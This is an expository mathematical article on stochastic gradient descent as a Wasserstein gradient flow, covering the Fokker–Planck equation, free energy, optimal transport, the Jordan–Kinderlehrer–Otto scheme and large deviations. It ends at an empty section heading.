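# Stochastic gradient descent as a gradient flow in Wasserstein space

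## What are noisy training, free energy and the Wasserstein distance?

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method for training neural networks. It makes many small corrections to the network's adjustable numbers, the weights, estimating each correction from a few randomly picked training examples. Two runs of the same program therefore end at different weights. Across many runs, the weights at a given moment have a probability distribution, which changes during training.

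That change has an exact description for an idealised kind of noise. In 1998, Richard Jordan, David Kinderlehrer and Felix Otto proved that the distribution of a diffusing particle follows the path of steepest descent on the free energy, a quantity from physics. The result holds when the distance between distributions is measured by optimal transport, the theory of the most efficient way to move mass. The noise in real training differs from the ideal kind, so how much of the theorem applies to neural networks is an open question.

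### One step of training

Write $\theta$ for the list of all the weights and $\ell_i(\theta)$ for the network's error on training example $i$. The loss is the average error over the $N$ examples, $L(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_i \ell_i(\theta)$. Its gradient $\nabla L$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. SGD steps the opposite way, but with an estimate of the gradient from a random batch of $B$ examples:

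$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\eta\, g_k,\qquad g_k=\frac1B\sum_{i\in \text{batch}}\nabla \ell_i(\theta_k).$$

The number $\eta$ is the step size, or learning rate. On average $g_k$ equals $\nabla L(\theta_k)$, so a step of SGD is a step of plain gradient descent plus an error with mean zero. How large the error is, and in which directions, depends on how much the gradients of single examples differ from one another. The covariance matrix of those gradients records this:

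$$C(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_i \nabla \ell_i\,\nabla \ell_i^{\top}-\nabla L\,\nabla L^{\top}.$$

Each diagonal entry of $C$ is the variance across examples of the gradient with respect to one weight. Averaging over a batch of $B$ independent draws reduces the covariance to $C/B$, because the cross terms between different draws vanish. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017) show this in an appendix to *Stochastic Gradient Descent Performs Variational Inference*. If no example can appear twice in a batch, the covariance is also multiplied by about $1-B/N$, which falls to zero when the batch is the whole data set. This factor can be ignored when the batch is much smaller than the data set, as it usually is.

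For example, suppose a toy problem has a single weight $\theta$, half of the examples have $x_i=-1$ and half have $x_i=+1$, and $\ell_i=(\theta-x_i)^2/2$. The loss is then $\theta^2/2$ plus a constant, with its minimum at zero, and $C=1$ for every $\theta$. Let $B=1$ and $\eta=0.1$. If the weight is exactly at the minimum, the next step moves it to either $-0.1$ or $+0.1$, and it never comes to rest.

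### One run jumps, many runs flow

A single run is a point that jumps about in the space of weights. If we repeat the run a thousand times, each time with a fresh initialisation and fresh batches, the weights after $k$ steps form a cloud of points. As the number of runs grows, the cloud approaches a smooth density $\rho(\theta,t)$, the distribution of the weights at time $t=\eta k$, which changes gradually even though each run jumps. This density describes how often runs end up in each region of weight space. Okanohara (2026) uses the same construction in *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* and points out that the density does not represent a Bayesian belief about the right weights. Nobody trains a large network thousands of times to plot $\rho$, and a density over millions of weights could not be plotted anyway, but as a theoretical object it obeys a simple equation.

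To reach that equation one first replaces the jumps by continuous motion. Each step adds noise with covariance $\eta^2C/B$, and one unit of time contains $1/\eta$ steps, so noise builds up at the rate $\eta C/B$. In the limit of small steps this suggests

$$d\theta=-\nabla L\,dt+\sqrt{\eta/B}\;C^{1/2}\,dW,$$

where $W$ is Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose increments over a time $dt$ are Gaussian with variance $dt$ in each direction. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, give this equation as a schematic approximation, and a good deal goes into it. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, list what they assume. The batch gradient is an average of many independent terms, so by the central limit theorem they treat its error as Gaussian. The steps or the gradients must be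 small enough for the difference between jumps and continuous motion not to matter. They also hold $C$ constant and the loss quadratic, which is reasonable only once a run has settled near a minimum. For the early phase of training, when the weights are still on their way there, they concede that the assumptions often fail.

The theorem of 1998 needs one more simplification, that $C$ is the same multiple $\sigma^2$ of the identity matrix everywhere. The noise is then equally strong in every direction (isotropic), and the equation becomes the Langevin equation,

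$$d\theta=-\nabla L\,dt+\sqrt{2T}\,dW,\qquad T=\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2B}.$$

The number $T$ is the temperature, by analogy with the jostling of a particle in a warm fluid. In the toy problem $T=0.1\times1/2=0.05$, and doubling the batch would halve it. (Conventions vary: Chaudhari and Soatto give the name temperature to $\eta/(2B)$ alone and leave $C$ in the equation as a separate matrix.) With one weight, isotropy is no restriction. With thousands it is a severe one, and real networks come nowhere near meeting it. One can bring the ideal case about by hand, though, with the full gradient and fresh Gaussian noise $\xi_k$ at every step:

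$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\eta\nabla L(\theta_k)+\sqrt{2\eta T}\,\xi_k.$$

This is the Langevin algorithm, and in it $T$ is simply a setting that the user chooses.

If every run obeys the Langevin equation, the density of runs obeys the Fokker–Planck equation,

$$\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial t}=\nabla\cdot(\rho\,\nabla L)+T\,\Delta\rho .$$

The first term carries probability down the slope of the loss. The second spreads it out, exactly as heat spreads through a metal bar. The two look like different kinds of process, but a small piece of algebra merges them. Since $\nabla\rho=\rho\,\nabla\log\rho$, the spreading term $T\Delta\rho$ equals $\nabla\cdot(\rho\,T\nabla\log\rho)$, and so

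$$\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial t}+\nabla\cdot(\rho\, v)=0,\qquad v=-\nabla\,(L+T\log\rho).$$

An equation of this form is a continuity equation. Probability is neither created nor destroyed, so the amount in a region changes only by flowing across the region's boundary. The density therefore moves like a fluid with velocity $v$, towards lower loss and away from places where runs are crowded.

The velocity field $v$ describes the motion of a second, imagined set of points, which start from the same distribution as the runs and follow $v$ without noise. The runs themselves have no velocity, because paths that obey the Langevin equation are too jagged. At every moment, the imagined points have the same density as the runs. Peyré (2025), in *Optimal and Diffusion Transports in Machine Learning*, explains this switch between tracking a density and tracking particles that a velocity field carries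 along. When $L+T\log\rho$ becomes constant, the imagined points stop, while the runs keep moving, with as many entering each region as leaving it.

### Entropy, free energy and the Gibbs distribution

The combination $L+T\log\rho$ comes from the free energy, and to define that one needs the entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads:

$$H(\rho)=-\int\rho\log\rho\;d\theta .$$

A uniform distribution on an interval of length $a$ has entropy $\log a$. Halving the interval lowers the entropy by $\log 2$, and as the interval shrinks to a point the entropy goes to minus infinity. The free energy of $\rho$ is the mean loss minus $T$ times the entropy,

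$$F(\rho)=\int L\,\rho\;d\theta-T\,H(\rho).$$

A distribution has low free energy if its runs have low loss and also differ a good deal from one another. *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025) describes free energy as a trade-off between training loss and the entropy of the weights. The temperature $T$ sets how heavily entropy counts in this trade-off. Stretching a distribution by a factor of $e\approx2.7$ along one direction raises its entropy by one, which lowers the free energy if the mean loss rises by less than $T$. A single trained network is a single point, which has infinite free energy at any positive temperature, so free energy is a property only of the distribution over runs.

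The distribution that strikes the best bargain is the Gibbs distribution (physicists also say Boltzmann distribution),

$$\pi(\theta)=\frac{e^{-L(\theta)/T}}{Z},\qquad Z=\int e^{-L/T}\,d\theta .$$

To see why, one needs the relative entropy, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D(\rho\,\|\,\pi)=\int\rho\log(\rho/\pi)\,d\theta$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide. Taking the logarithm of $\pi$ gives $L=-T\log\pi-T\log Z$. Putting this into the free energy gives

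$$F(\rho)=\int\rho\,(-T\log\pi-T\log Z)\,d\theta+T\int\rho\log\rho\,d\theta$$
$$\phantom{F(\rho)}=T\,D(\rho\,\|\,\pi)-T\log Z .$$

The last term does not depend on $\rho$, so free energy is $T$ times the relative entropy to the Gibbs distribution, plus a constant. The fact that $\pi$ minimises the free energy was once a separate principle of physics, due to Gibbs, but *Gradient Flows as Optimal Controlled Evolutions* (2025) calls it a trivial consequence of this identity. The Gibbs distribution is also where the flow stops, since $L+T\log\pi$ is the constant $-T\log Z$, whose gradient is zero.

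In the toy problem $\pi$ is a Gaussian around zero with variance $T=0.05$, so a typical run sits about 0.22 from the minimum. When a one-dimensional loss has several well-separated basins, and $T is low enough for each to look quadratic, a basin's share of the Gibbs distribution is proportional to $e^{-L_{\min}/T}$ divided by the square root of the curvature at its bottom. If two basins are equally deep but have curvatures 1 and 100, the wide basin holds ten times as much probability as the narrow one. The narrow basin would have to be deeper by $T\log 10$, or about $2.3\,T$, to hold as much as the wide one. If the curvatures differed by the same factor in twenty directions at once, it would have to be deeper by $46\,T$. Reasoning like this is behind the idea that noisy training favours wide minima, and it is only as reliable as the assumption that the runs follow a Gibbs distribution.

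The Gibbs distribution also exists only if $Z$ is finite. If the loss stays bounded as some weights go to infinity, the integral that defines $Z$ diverges. Chaudhari and Soatto avoid this problem by confining the weights to a bounded region, and note that a loss that grows without limit at large weights would also work. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, makes the loss grow this way.

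### The Wasserstein distance

Relative entropy is a poor measure of how far a distribution has to travel. If two distributions do not overlap, the relative entropy between them is infinite, whether they lie a hair's breadth or a mile apart. Optimal transport starts from the travelling. Treat each distribution as a unit of earth in a certain shape, and consider every way of rearranging the first shape into the second. A rearrangement, or plan, is a joint distribution $\gamma(x,y)$ which records how much mass goes from $x$ to $y$. The Wasserstein distance $W_2$ is the square root of the least possible mean squared displacement:

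$$W_2(\rho_0,\rho_1)^2=\min_{\gamma}\int\|x-y\|^2\,d\gamma(x,y).$$

Suppose two equal piles sit at 0 and 1 on a line and must move to 3 and 4. One plan sends 0 to 3 and 1 to 4, so each pile travels 3 units and the mean squared displacement is 9. The other sends 0 to 4 and 1 to 3, for a mean squared displacement of $(16+4)/2=10$. The first plan is better, so $W_2=\sqrt{9}=3$. On a line, the best plan always keeps the mass in its original left-to-right order. For training, the best plan pairs each run in one cloud with a run in another so that the mean squared difference between the partners' weights is as small as possible. $W_2$ is the square root of that minimum.

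Finding the best plan is usually hard, but Gaussians have a formula. In one dimension, for means $m_0,m_1$ and standard deviations $s_0,s_1$,

$$W_2^2=(m_1-m_0)^2+(s_1-s_0)^2 .$$

As *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) remarks, this is the ordinary distance between two points in a plane with the mean on one axis and the standard deviation on the other. A Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 lies at distance 5 from one with mean 3 and standard deviation 5. In more dimensions the means enter in the same way, and the second term becomes an expression in the two covariance matrices, which *Procrustes Wasserstein Metric* (2025) writes out as

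$$\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_0+\Sigma_1-2\,(\Sigma_1^{1/2}\Sigma_0\Sigma_1^{1/2})^{1/2}\right).$$

With a single dimension it collapses to $s_0^2+s_1^2-2s_0s_1$, the square above.

So far the definition compares a start with a finish and leaves out the journey. Jean-David Benamou and Yann Brenier put the journey in. They showed that

$$W_2(\rho_0,\rho_1)^2=\min_{\rho,\,v}\int_0^1\!\!\int\|v(\theta,t)\|^2\rho(\theta,t)\;d\theta\,dt,$$

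where the minimum runs over all flows that obey the continuity equation and carry $\rho_0$ to $\rho_1$ in one unit of time. The inner integral is the mean squared velocity, which is twice the kinetic energy of a fluid of unit mass. In the example with the piles, both can slide at a steady speed of 3, and the integral is 9, as it should be. If they rush across at speed 6 in half the time and then wait, it is $36\times\tfrac12=18$. The cheapest flow moves every bit of mass in a straight line at constant speed. Given a time $\tau$ instead of one unit, it costs $W_2^2/\tau$, so a slower journey is a cheaper one.

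The formula applies directly to the Fokker–Planck equation, which already describes a density carried by a velocity field. Peyré stresses that infinitely many velocity fields can produce the same moving density. For example, a round Gaussian cloud can spin about its centre without changing its density, though the spinning takes energy. Among the fields that produce the same moving density, the one with the least energy is always the gradient of some function. The Langevin velocity $v=-\nabla(L+T\log\rho)$ is such a gradient. At each instant, then, $\rho$ moves with the least energy needed for its change in density, and its mean squared velocity equals the square of its speed in $W_2$. As Okanohara notes, the whole path can still be longer than the shortest one between its endpoints, because the slope of the loss determines the flow's direction at each moment.

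Wasserstein space is the set of distributions with $W_2$ as its distance. In the machine-learning literature, the distribution can be over training runs, with each point being the complete set of weights from one run, or over the neurons in a single network, with each point being one neuron. Training is called a Wasserstein gradient flow in both cases, often in the same words, but a theorem about one case does not in general apply to the other. Here $\rho$ means the distribution over runs, except in passages about neurons.

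### Gradient flow and its two Euler steps

In ordinary space a gradient flow is a curve that always heads straight downhill on some function $f$:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-\nabla f(x).$$

The steepest downhill direction depends on how one measures length. It is the direction that lowers $f$ the most among all short moves of equal length, and changing the measure of length changes which moves are equal. Lavie and colleagues give the everyday example of optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient by a matrix $P$, so that roughly $d\theta/dt=-P\nabla L$. This is also steepest descent if one measures a small move $d\theta$ by $d\theta^{\top}P^{-1}d\theta$ instead of its ordinary squared length. *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (2021) describes a Wasserstein gradient flow as the same idea applied to probability distributions, with $W_2$ as the measure of distance.

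A computer has to follow a flow in finite steps, and there are two simple ways to do so. The explicit Euler step uses the slope at the current point, and the implicit Euler step uses the slope at the point where the step will end:

$$\text{explicit:}\quad x_{k+1}=x_k-\eta\nabla f(x_k),\qquad\qquad \text{implicit:}\quad x_{k+1}=x_k-\eta\nabla f(x_{k+1}).$$

Gradient descent uses the explicit step. The implicit step takes more work, because $x_{k+1}$ appears on both sides of the equation and has to be solved for, but it is much more stable. For $f(x)=x^2/2$ and the very large step size $\eta=3$, the true flow shrinks $x$ to about a twentieth of its value, and the implicit step shrinks it to a quarter. The explicit step turns $x$ into $-2x$, which is further from the minimum, and repeating it makes the iterates diverge. On a quadratic bowl, the explicit step is stable only when $\eta$ is less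 than 2 divided by the largest curvature.

The steadiness has a simple reason. Santambrogio (2016), in *{Euclidean, Metric, and Wasserstein} Gradient Flows*, obtains the implicit step from a minimisation:

$$x_{k+1}=\arg\min_x\;\left\{f(x)+\frac{\|x-x_k\|^2}{2\eta}\right\}.$$

Setting the gradient of the bracket to zero gives back the implicit rule. Staying put at $x_k$ is always one of the options, and there the bracket equals $f(x_k)$. The minimiser can do no worse, so

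$$f(x_{k+1})+\frac{\|x_{k+1}-x_k\|^2}{2\eta}\le f(x_k),$$

and $f$ cannot go up, however large the step.

Written as a minimisation, the step also requires no gradients, only the values of a function and the distances between points, so it still makes sense when the points are probability distributions. With the free energy as the function and $W_2$ as the distance, it becomes the JKO step, on which Jordan, Kinderlehrer and Otto based their proof.

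## How does the Jordan–Kinderlehrer–Otto scheme turn diffusion into steepest descent?

Before 1998, mathematicians knew that the Gibbs distribution minimises the free energy $F$, and that $F$ can only fall along a solution of the Fokker–Planck equation. Neither fact implies that $F$ falls as steeply as possible. Jordan, Kinderlehrer and Otto (1998), in *The Variational Formulation of the Fokker-Planck Equation*, proved that it does when $W_2$ measures the distance between distributions. Their proof builds the solution out of JKO steps. With $\tau$ for the duration of a step (to keep it apart from the learning rate $\eta$), the step from $\rho_{k-1}$ is

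$$\rho_k=\arg\min_\rho\left\{F(\rho)+\frac{W_2(\rho_{k-1},\rho)^2}{2\tau}\right\}.$$

When the loss is constant, $F$ is $-T$ times the entropy, and each step balances the gain in entropy against how far mass must move. Repeating this with tiny steps produces ordinary diffusion. The scheme thus gives a precise meaning to the old idea that diffusion comes from a tendency towards maximum entropy.

### What the theorem assumes and proves

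The loss $L$ must be smooth and non-negative and satisfy $\|\nabla L\|\le c\,(L+1)$ everywhere for some constant $c$, which allows at most exponential growth. The starting density must have a finite mean square $\int\|\theta\|^2\rho_0\,d\theta$ and finite free energy. Under these conditions, every JKO step has exactly one minimiser. Holding each $\rho_k$ fixed for a time $\tau$ gives a density that is piecewise constant in time. As $\tau$ shrinks to zero, this density converges at every time $t$ to the unique solution of the Fokker–Planck equation.

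The convergence is weak in $L^1$, so the average of any bounded function of the weights converges, as does the probability of any region of weight space. Jordan and colleagues remark that a finer analysis shows that the total absolute difference between the two densities, integrated over any finite time interval, also goes to zero. The theorem gives no rate. For the free energy, later theory gives one if the curvature of the loss never drops below some fixed number, which may be negative. The $W_2$ error over a fixed time interval is then at most proportional to $\tau$. *Implicit Bias of the JKO Scheme* (Halmos and Hanin, 2025) starts from this result.

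The theorem does not assume that a Gibbs distribution exists. If the loss is constant on the whole of space, the density spreads forever and there is no Gibbs distribution. The theorem still applies, since it describes the direction in which the density moves at each moment, whether or not the density converges.

These conditions are mild by the standards of the field, yet very small networks violate them. One example is a network with two weights whose output is $ab$ times its input, with loss $\frac12(ab-1)^2$. Along the curve $ab=2$ the loss stays at $\frac12$, but its gradient has length $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, which is unbounded. Weight decay fixes this example, but not a chain of four weights. Networks whose activation functions have kinks also fail the smoothness condition. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the question remains open for these losses.

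### From one step to the Fokker–Planck equation

The original paper's derivation uses a perturbation of the minimiser $\rho_k$ to find the resulting change. Let $\gamma$ be the best plan from $\rho_{k-1}$ to $\rho_k$, which pairs each end point $y$ with the point $x$ from which its mass came. The perturbation moves every end point $y$ to $y+\varepsilon\,\xi(y)$, where $\varepsilon$ is small and $\xi$ is any smooth vector field that vanishes outside a bounded region.

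The mean loss changes by $\varepsilon\int\nabla L\cdot\xi\,\rho_k\,d\theta$. Where $\xi$ spreads points apart the entropy rises, in total by $\varepsilon\int(\nabla\cdot\xi)\,\rho_k\,d\theta$, and the free energy falls by $T$ times as much. The transport term grows by at most $\frac{\varepsilon}{\tau}\int(y-x)\cdot\xi(y)\,d\gamma$, because the old pairing with shifted end points is still a valid plan, even if a better one now exists. As $\rho_k$ is a minimiser, these changes cannot add up to less than zero. The same holds for $-\xi$, so they add up to exactly zero:

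$$\frac1\tau\int(y-x)\cdot\xi(y)\,d\gamma(x,y)+\int\left(\nabla L\cdot\xi-T\,\nabla\cdot\xi\right)\rho_k\,d\theta=0 .$$

Integration by parts turns $-T\int(\nabla\cdot\xi)\rho_k$ into $\int\xi\cdot(T\nabla\log\rho_k)\,\rho_k$. Since $\xi$ was arbitrary,

$$\frac{y-x}{\tau}=-\nabla\,(L+T\log\rho_k)(y).$$

This is an implicit Euler step for each imagined point of the fluid. Its right-hand side is the velocity $v$ from the continuity form of the Fokker–Planck equation, evaluated at the end of the step. The term $T\log\rho_k$ replaces the noise of the individual runs.

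To reach the equation itself, choose $\xi=\nabla\varphi$ for a smooth test function $\varphi$ whose second derivatives nowhere exceed $M$. By Taylor's theorem $(y-x)\cdot\nabla\varphi(y)$ differs from $\varphi(y)-\varphi(x)$ by at most $\frac M2\|y-x\|^2$. Hence

$$\int\varphi\,\frac{\rho_k-\rho_{k-1}}{\tau}\,d\theta=\int\left(T\Delta\varphi-\nabla L\cdot\nabla\varphi\right)\rho_k\,d\theta+e_k,\qquad |e_k|\le\frac{M}{2\tau}\,W_2(\rho_{k-1},\rho_k)^2 .$$

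Without $e_k$, this would be one time step of the Fokker–Planck equation, averaged against $\varphi$. The errors vanish in the limit because the steps are short. Every implicit step satisfies $W_2(\rho_{k-1},\rho_k)^2\le2\tau\,[F(\rho_{k-1})-F(\rho_k)]$, so the squared distances over the whole run sum to at most $2\tau$ times the total fall in free energy. The accumulated error is then at most $M\tau$ times that fall, so it goes to zero with $\tau$.

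If the loss grows too slowly for a Gibbs distribution to exist, $F$ has no lower bound, so its total decrease might be infinite. With a constant loss, for example, spreading the density widely enough makes its entropy arbitrarily large. Jordan and colleagues rule out an infinite decrease in finite time by showing that mass can travel only a limited distance in that time.

### Otto's geometry

Jordan, Kinderlehrer and Otto worked in discrete steps because, as far as they knew, the Wasserstein distance did not come from a metric tensor, the rule that assigns a length to every infinitesimal move on a curved surface. Without such a rule, "steepest descent" has no direct meaning in continuous time. Otto developed one in a 2001 paper, at least as a way of calculating. Peyré credits Lafferty with first proposing such a structure.

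An infinitesimal move of $\rho$ is a rate of change $s=\partial\rho/\partial t$ whose integral is zero. Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the velocity fields, both gradients, that produce two moves $s_1$ and $s_2$ with the least energy. Otto's inner product of the moves is

$$\langle s_1,s_2\rangle_\rho=\int v_1\cdot v_2\;\rho\,d\theta .$$

The squared length of a move is therefore its mean squared velocity, and adding up these lengths along the shortest path gives $W_2$, by the formula of Benamou and Brenier. The density $\rho$ appears inside the inner product, so the same change $s$ can be long at one distribution and short at another. For example, adding probability to a region is a longer move when the probability has to come from far away than when there is plenty nearby.

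The gradient follows from the ordinary definition: its inner product with any move must equal the rate at which the function changes along that move. Write $\delta F/\delta\rho$ for the first variation of $F$, the function that satisfies $F(\rho+\varepsilon s)\approx F(\rho)+\varepsilon\int\frac{\delta F}{\delta\rho}\,s\,d\theta$. If a field $v$ carries the move, then $s=-\nabla\cdot(\rho v)$, and integration by parts gives

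$$\frac{dF}{dt}=\int\frac{\delta F}{\delta\rho}\,s\;d\theta=\int\nabla\frac{\delta F}{\delta\rho}\cdot v\;\rho\,d\theta .$$

The velocity field of the Wasserstein gradient is thus $\nabla(\delta F/\delta\rho)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, among all fields with a given mean squared velocity, $F$ falls fastest when $v$ points exactly against it. The gradient flow is

$$\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial t}=\nabla\cdot\left(\rho\,\nabla\frac{\delta F}{\delta\rho}\right).$$

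The free energy has the first variation $\delta F/\delta\rho=L+T\log\rho+T$. Taking the gradient removes the constant $T$ and leaves the Fokker–Planck equation. If the distance between densities were their ordinary squared difference instead, steepest descent on the same $F$ would be $\partial\rho/\partial t=-(L+T\log\rho)$ plus a constant. Probability would then fade out in one place and appear in another without crossing the space between, which is impossible for a collection of continuously moving runs.

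Peletier (2012), in *Energies, gradient flows, and large deviations*, calls this description of the flow simple but formal. One obstacle is that a finite cloud of points can be arbitrarily close to a smooth density in $W_2$ and still have infinite free energy, so $F$ is not even continuous, let alone differentiable in the usual sense. The JKO step avoids this difficulty because it needs no gradients.

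### A Gaussian in a quadratic bowl

One case can be worked out completely. Let there be a single weight with loss $L=\lambda\theta^2/2$, and let the runs have a Gaussian distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. The entropy of a Gaussian is $\log s$ plus a constant, so

$$F=\frac\lambda2\,(m^2+s^2)-T\log s+\text{constant}.$$

The next distribution is Gaussian as well. Among all distributions with a given mean $m'$ and standard deviation $s'$, the mean loss is the same, and the Gaussian has the highest entropy. It also has the smallest transport cost, because the covariance between start and end points can never exceed $ss'$, and two Gaussians attain that limit. The search over all densities shrinks to a search over two numbers:

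$$\min_{m',\,s'}\left\{\frac\lambda2\,(m'^2+s'^2)-T\log s'+\frac{(m'-m)^2+(s'-s)^2}{2\tau}\right\}.$$

Setting the two derivatives to zero gives

$$m'=\frac{m}{1+\tau\lambda},\qquad \frac{s'-s}{\tau}+\lambda s'-\frac{T}{s'}=0 .$$

The second condition is a quadratic equation with one positive root,

$$s'=\frac{s+\sqrt{s^2+4\tau T(1+\tau\lambda)}}{2(1+\tau\lambda)} .$$

With $\lambda=T=1$, $s=2$ and $\tau=0.1$, one JKO step gives $s'=(2+\sqrt{4.44})/2.2\approx1.867$, so the variance falls from 4 to about 3.485. This is slightly less than the fall under the exact flow, whose variance at time $t$ is $1+3e^{-2t}$, or about 3.456 at $t=0.1$. By time 1 the exact variance is 1.406, while ten steps of length 0.1 give 1.464 and a single step of length 1 gives 1.866.

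The lag affects only the approach to equilibrium. If $s'=s$, the first term of the condition vanishes, leaving $\lambda s=T/s$, so the stationary variance is exactly $T/\lambda$ for every $\tau$. More generally, if a step starts from a distribution that minimises $F$, that distribution also minimises the whole bracket, so the scheme leaves the Gibbs distribution unchanged. The Langevin algorithm lacks this property, and on the same bowl its variance settles slightly above $T/\lambda$.

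Halmos and Hanin explain the lag for smooth cases in general. They show that JKO steps on $F$ agree, up to errors of order $\tau^2$, with the continuous gradient flow of a modified energy,

$$F(\rho)-\frac\tau4\int\|\nabla(L+T\log\rho)\|^2\rho\,d\theta .$$

The integral is the squared steepness of $F$ in Otto's geometry. Subtracting it slows the flow where the steepness changes quickly along the path. In the Gaussian example, the correction reduces the initial speed of $s$ from 1.5 to about 1.41. An explicit Euler step errs in the opposite direction, taking $s$ from 2 to 1.85 and the variance to 3.42, which is below the exact value.

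For other losses, an explicit step can make the free energy infinite, whereas a JKO step can never raise it. Halmos and Hanin revisit a known example with a quartic loss, in which a single explicit step from a standard Gaussian yields a distribution with no density and therefore infinite free energy. However, each JKO step requires optimising over all densities, and exact solutions exist only in special cases, such as Gaussians in a quadratic bowl of any dimension. For that case, *Gradient Flows in Uncertainty Propagation and Filtering of Linear Gaussian Systems* (2017) gives a closed formula for the new covariance matrix, and the formula's small-step limit is the covariance equation that follows from Fokker–Planck.

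### Why this metric?

So far, only its results justify the choice of $W_2$, and other choices work too. When $T=1$ and the loss is constant, the dynamics reduce to the heat equation $\partial\rho/\partial t=\Delta\rho$. This is also the gradient flow of $\frac12\int\|\nabla\rho\|^2$ when the ordinary squared difference measures distance, as Jordan and colleagues note, and of $\frac12\int\rho^2$ in another metric. Peletier lists five such pairings of energy and metric and notes that there are many more. All of these energies decrease along solutions, so the equation alone doesn't determine which one drives it.

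The pairings do differ once the number of runs is finite. A cloud of $n$ runs follows the Fokker–Planck equation only approximately, and the theory of large deviations gives the probability of a big departure. The simplest case has no motion in it. Draw $n$ independent runs from the Gibbs distribution $\pi$. By a theorem of Sanov, the chance that the cloud looks like some other distribution $\rho$ is roughly

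$$e^{-n\,D(\rho\,\|\,\pi)}=e^{-n\,[F(\rho)-F(\pi)]/T}.$$

Free energy therefore measures how improbable a distribution is. In the Gaussian example, the chance of seeing a variance of $2T/\lambda$ or more among $n$ runs is about $e^{-0.15\,n}$, which is a few in ten million for a hundred runs.

Adams, Dirr and colleagues (2010), in *From a large-deviations principle to the Wasserstein gradient flow*, carried the idea over to motion. Consider $n$ independent Brownian particles on a line with $T=1$ and no loss, whose cloud starts out close to $\rho_0$. The chance that it looks like $\rho$ after a time $\tau$ is roughly $e^{-nJ_\tau(\rho)}$, where

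$$J_\tau(\rho)=\min_\gamma\left\{\int\gamma\log\gamma-\int\rho_0\log\rho_0+\tfrac12\log(4\pi\tau)+\frac1{4\tau}\int|x-y|^2\,d\gamma\right\}$$

and the minimum runs over all plans $\gamma$ from $\rho_0$ to $\rho$. The last term comes from the exponent in the Gaussian probability of moving from $x$ to $y$. For small $\tau$ it dwarfs the others, so the minimising plan approaches the optimal transport plan, and $J_\tau$ is close to $W_2^2/(4\tau)$. The main result of the paper concerns the next term in the expansion:

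$$J_\tau(\rho)\approx\frac12\left\{H(\rho_0)-H(\rho)+\frac{W_2(\rho_0,\rho)^2}{2\tau}\right\}.$$

The JKO step minimises the bracket, up to the constant $H(\rho_0)$. For short times, the step therefore gives the most likely next distribution of a large cloud of independent particles, and the bracket's value at any other distribution measures how unlikely that distribution is. The other energy–metric pairs also reproduce the heat equation but get these fluctuations wrong.

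The proof covers a bounded interval and densities close to uniform, though Adams and colleagues expect the result to hold far more widely. *From large deviations to Wasserstein gradient flows in multiple dimensions* (2015) extends the same link beyond one dimension.

In this argument, the square in $W_2$ comes from the square in the Gaussian exponent, which in turn comes from the central limit theorem. Adams and colleagues ask whether systems with heavy-tailed jumps would have a different gradient structure. Even with light tails, the gradient structure depends on how the particles behave as well as on the equation for their density. Peletier describes particles on a lattice that may hop to a neighbouring site only if it is empty. Their density obeys the same heat equation, but their large deviations give a different entropy, which also counts empty sites, and a metric in which $\rho(1-\rho)$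 replaces $\rho$. Training runs with fresh random seeds do not obstruct one another, so the independent case applies to them.

### What detailed balance adds

Large deviations also apply to whole histories. Suppose that a least-energy velocity field $u$ carries $\rho$ along some path, which need not solve the Fokker–Planck equation. Once the start is fixed, the chance that $n$ Langevin runs follow this path is roughly $e^{-nI}$, with

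$$I=\frac1{4T}\int\!\!\int\|u+\nabla(L+T\log\rho)\|^2\rho\;d\theta\,dt .$$

The cost is zero only for the true flow. Multiplying out the square gives

$$I=\frac{F(\rho_{\text{end}})-F(\rho_{\text{start}})}{2T}+\frac1{4T}\int\!\!\int\left(\|u\|^2+\|\nabla(L+T\log\rho)\|^2\right)\rho\;d\theta\,dt .$$

The formula contains all the ingredients of the gradient flow: the driving function $F$, the squared speed in $W_2$ and the squared steepness of $F$. Mielke, Peletier and Renger (2013), in *On the relation between gradient flows and the large-deviation principle*, proved that this split is unique, in that at most one gradient structure reproduces all the values of a given cost function, up to a constant added to the driving function. Their framework also includes structures that no ordinary metric describes, because their energy loss is not quadratic in the speed.

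For independent random processes, Mielke and colleagues show that a gradient-flow structure driven by half the relative entropy to the stationary distribution, with equal dissipation for forward and backward motion, exists exactly when detailed balance holds. Detailed balance means that the stationary process has no net circulation, so it looks statistically the same run forwards or backwards.

The time symmetry also explains the factor $\frac12$, which Peletier admitted in 2012 he could justify only by saying that it works. Under detailed balance, the value of $I$ for a path minus its value for the reversed path equals the change in relative entropy. The speed and steepness terms in $I$ are the same in both directions, so they cancel, while the first term changes sign and so counts twice. The driving function must therefore be half the relative entropy.

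Langevin runs satisfy detailed balance because their drift is the gradient of a loss. If the loss is a round bowl and we add a steady force that swirls around its bottom, the Gibbs distribution is still stationary, but the runs now circulate. For drifts that are not gradients, Mielke and colleagues still obtain the $W_2$ metric from the large deviations, but they do not in general obtain a function whose steepest descent gives the motion. This matters for SGD because mini-batch noise can also break detailed balance.

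Some of the structure is conventional. Multiplying $F$ and $W_2^2$ by the same constant changes neither the steps nor the flow, so one can equally well pair relative entropy with $W_2^2/T$. Someone who needs only the deterministic density $\rho(\theta,t)$ can use any of the other pairings. The ordinary distance between weight vectors inside $W_2$ is less arbitrary, because it reflects noise of equal strength in all directions. If the noise were Gaussian with a constant covariance matrix $D$, the exponent would contain $(x-y)^\top D^{-1}(x-y)$, and so would the transport cost.

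A fall in free energy during training cannot show that the weights follow a gradient flow. Mielke and colleagues point out that the relative entropy to a stationary distribution decreases even without detailed balance, as do many other convex measures of the difference from that distribution.

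## In what sense does training take discrete steps of this flow?

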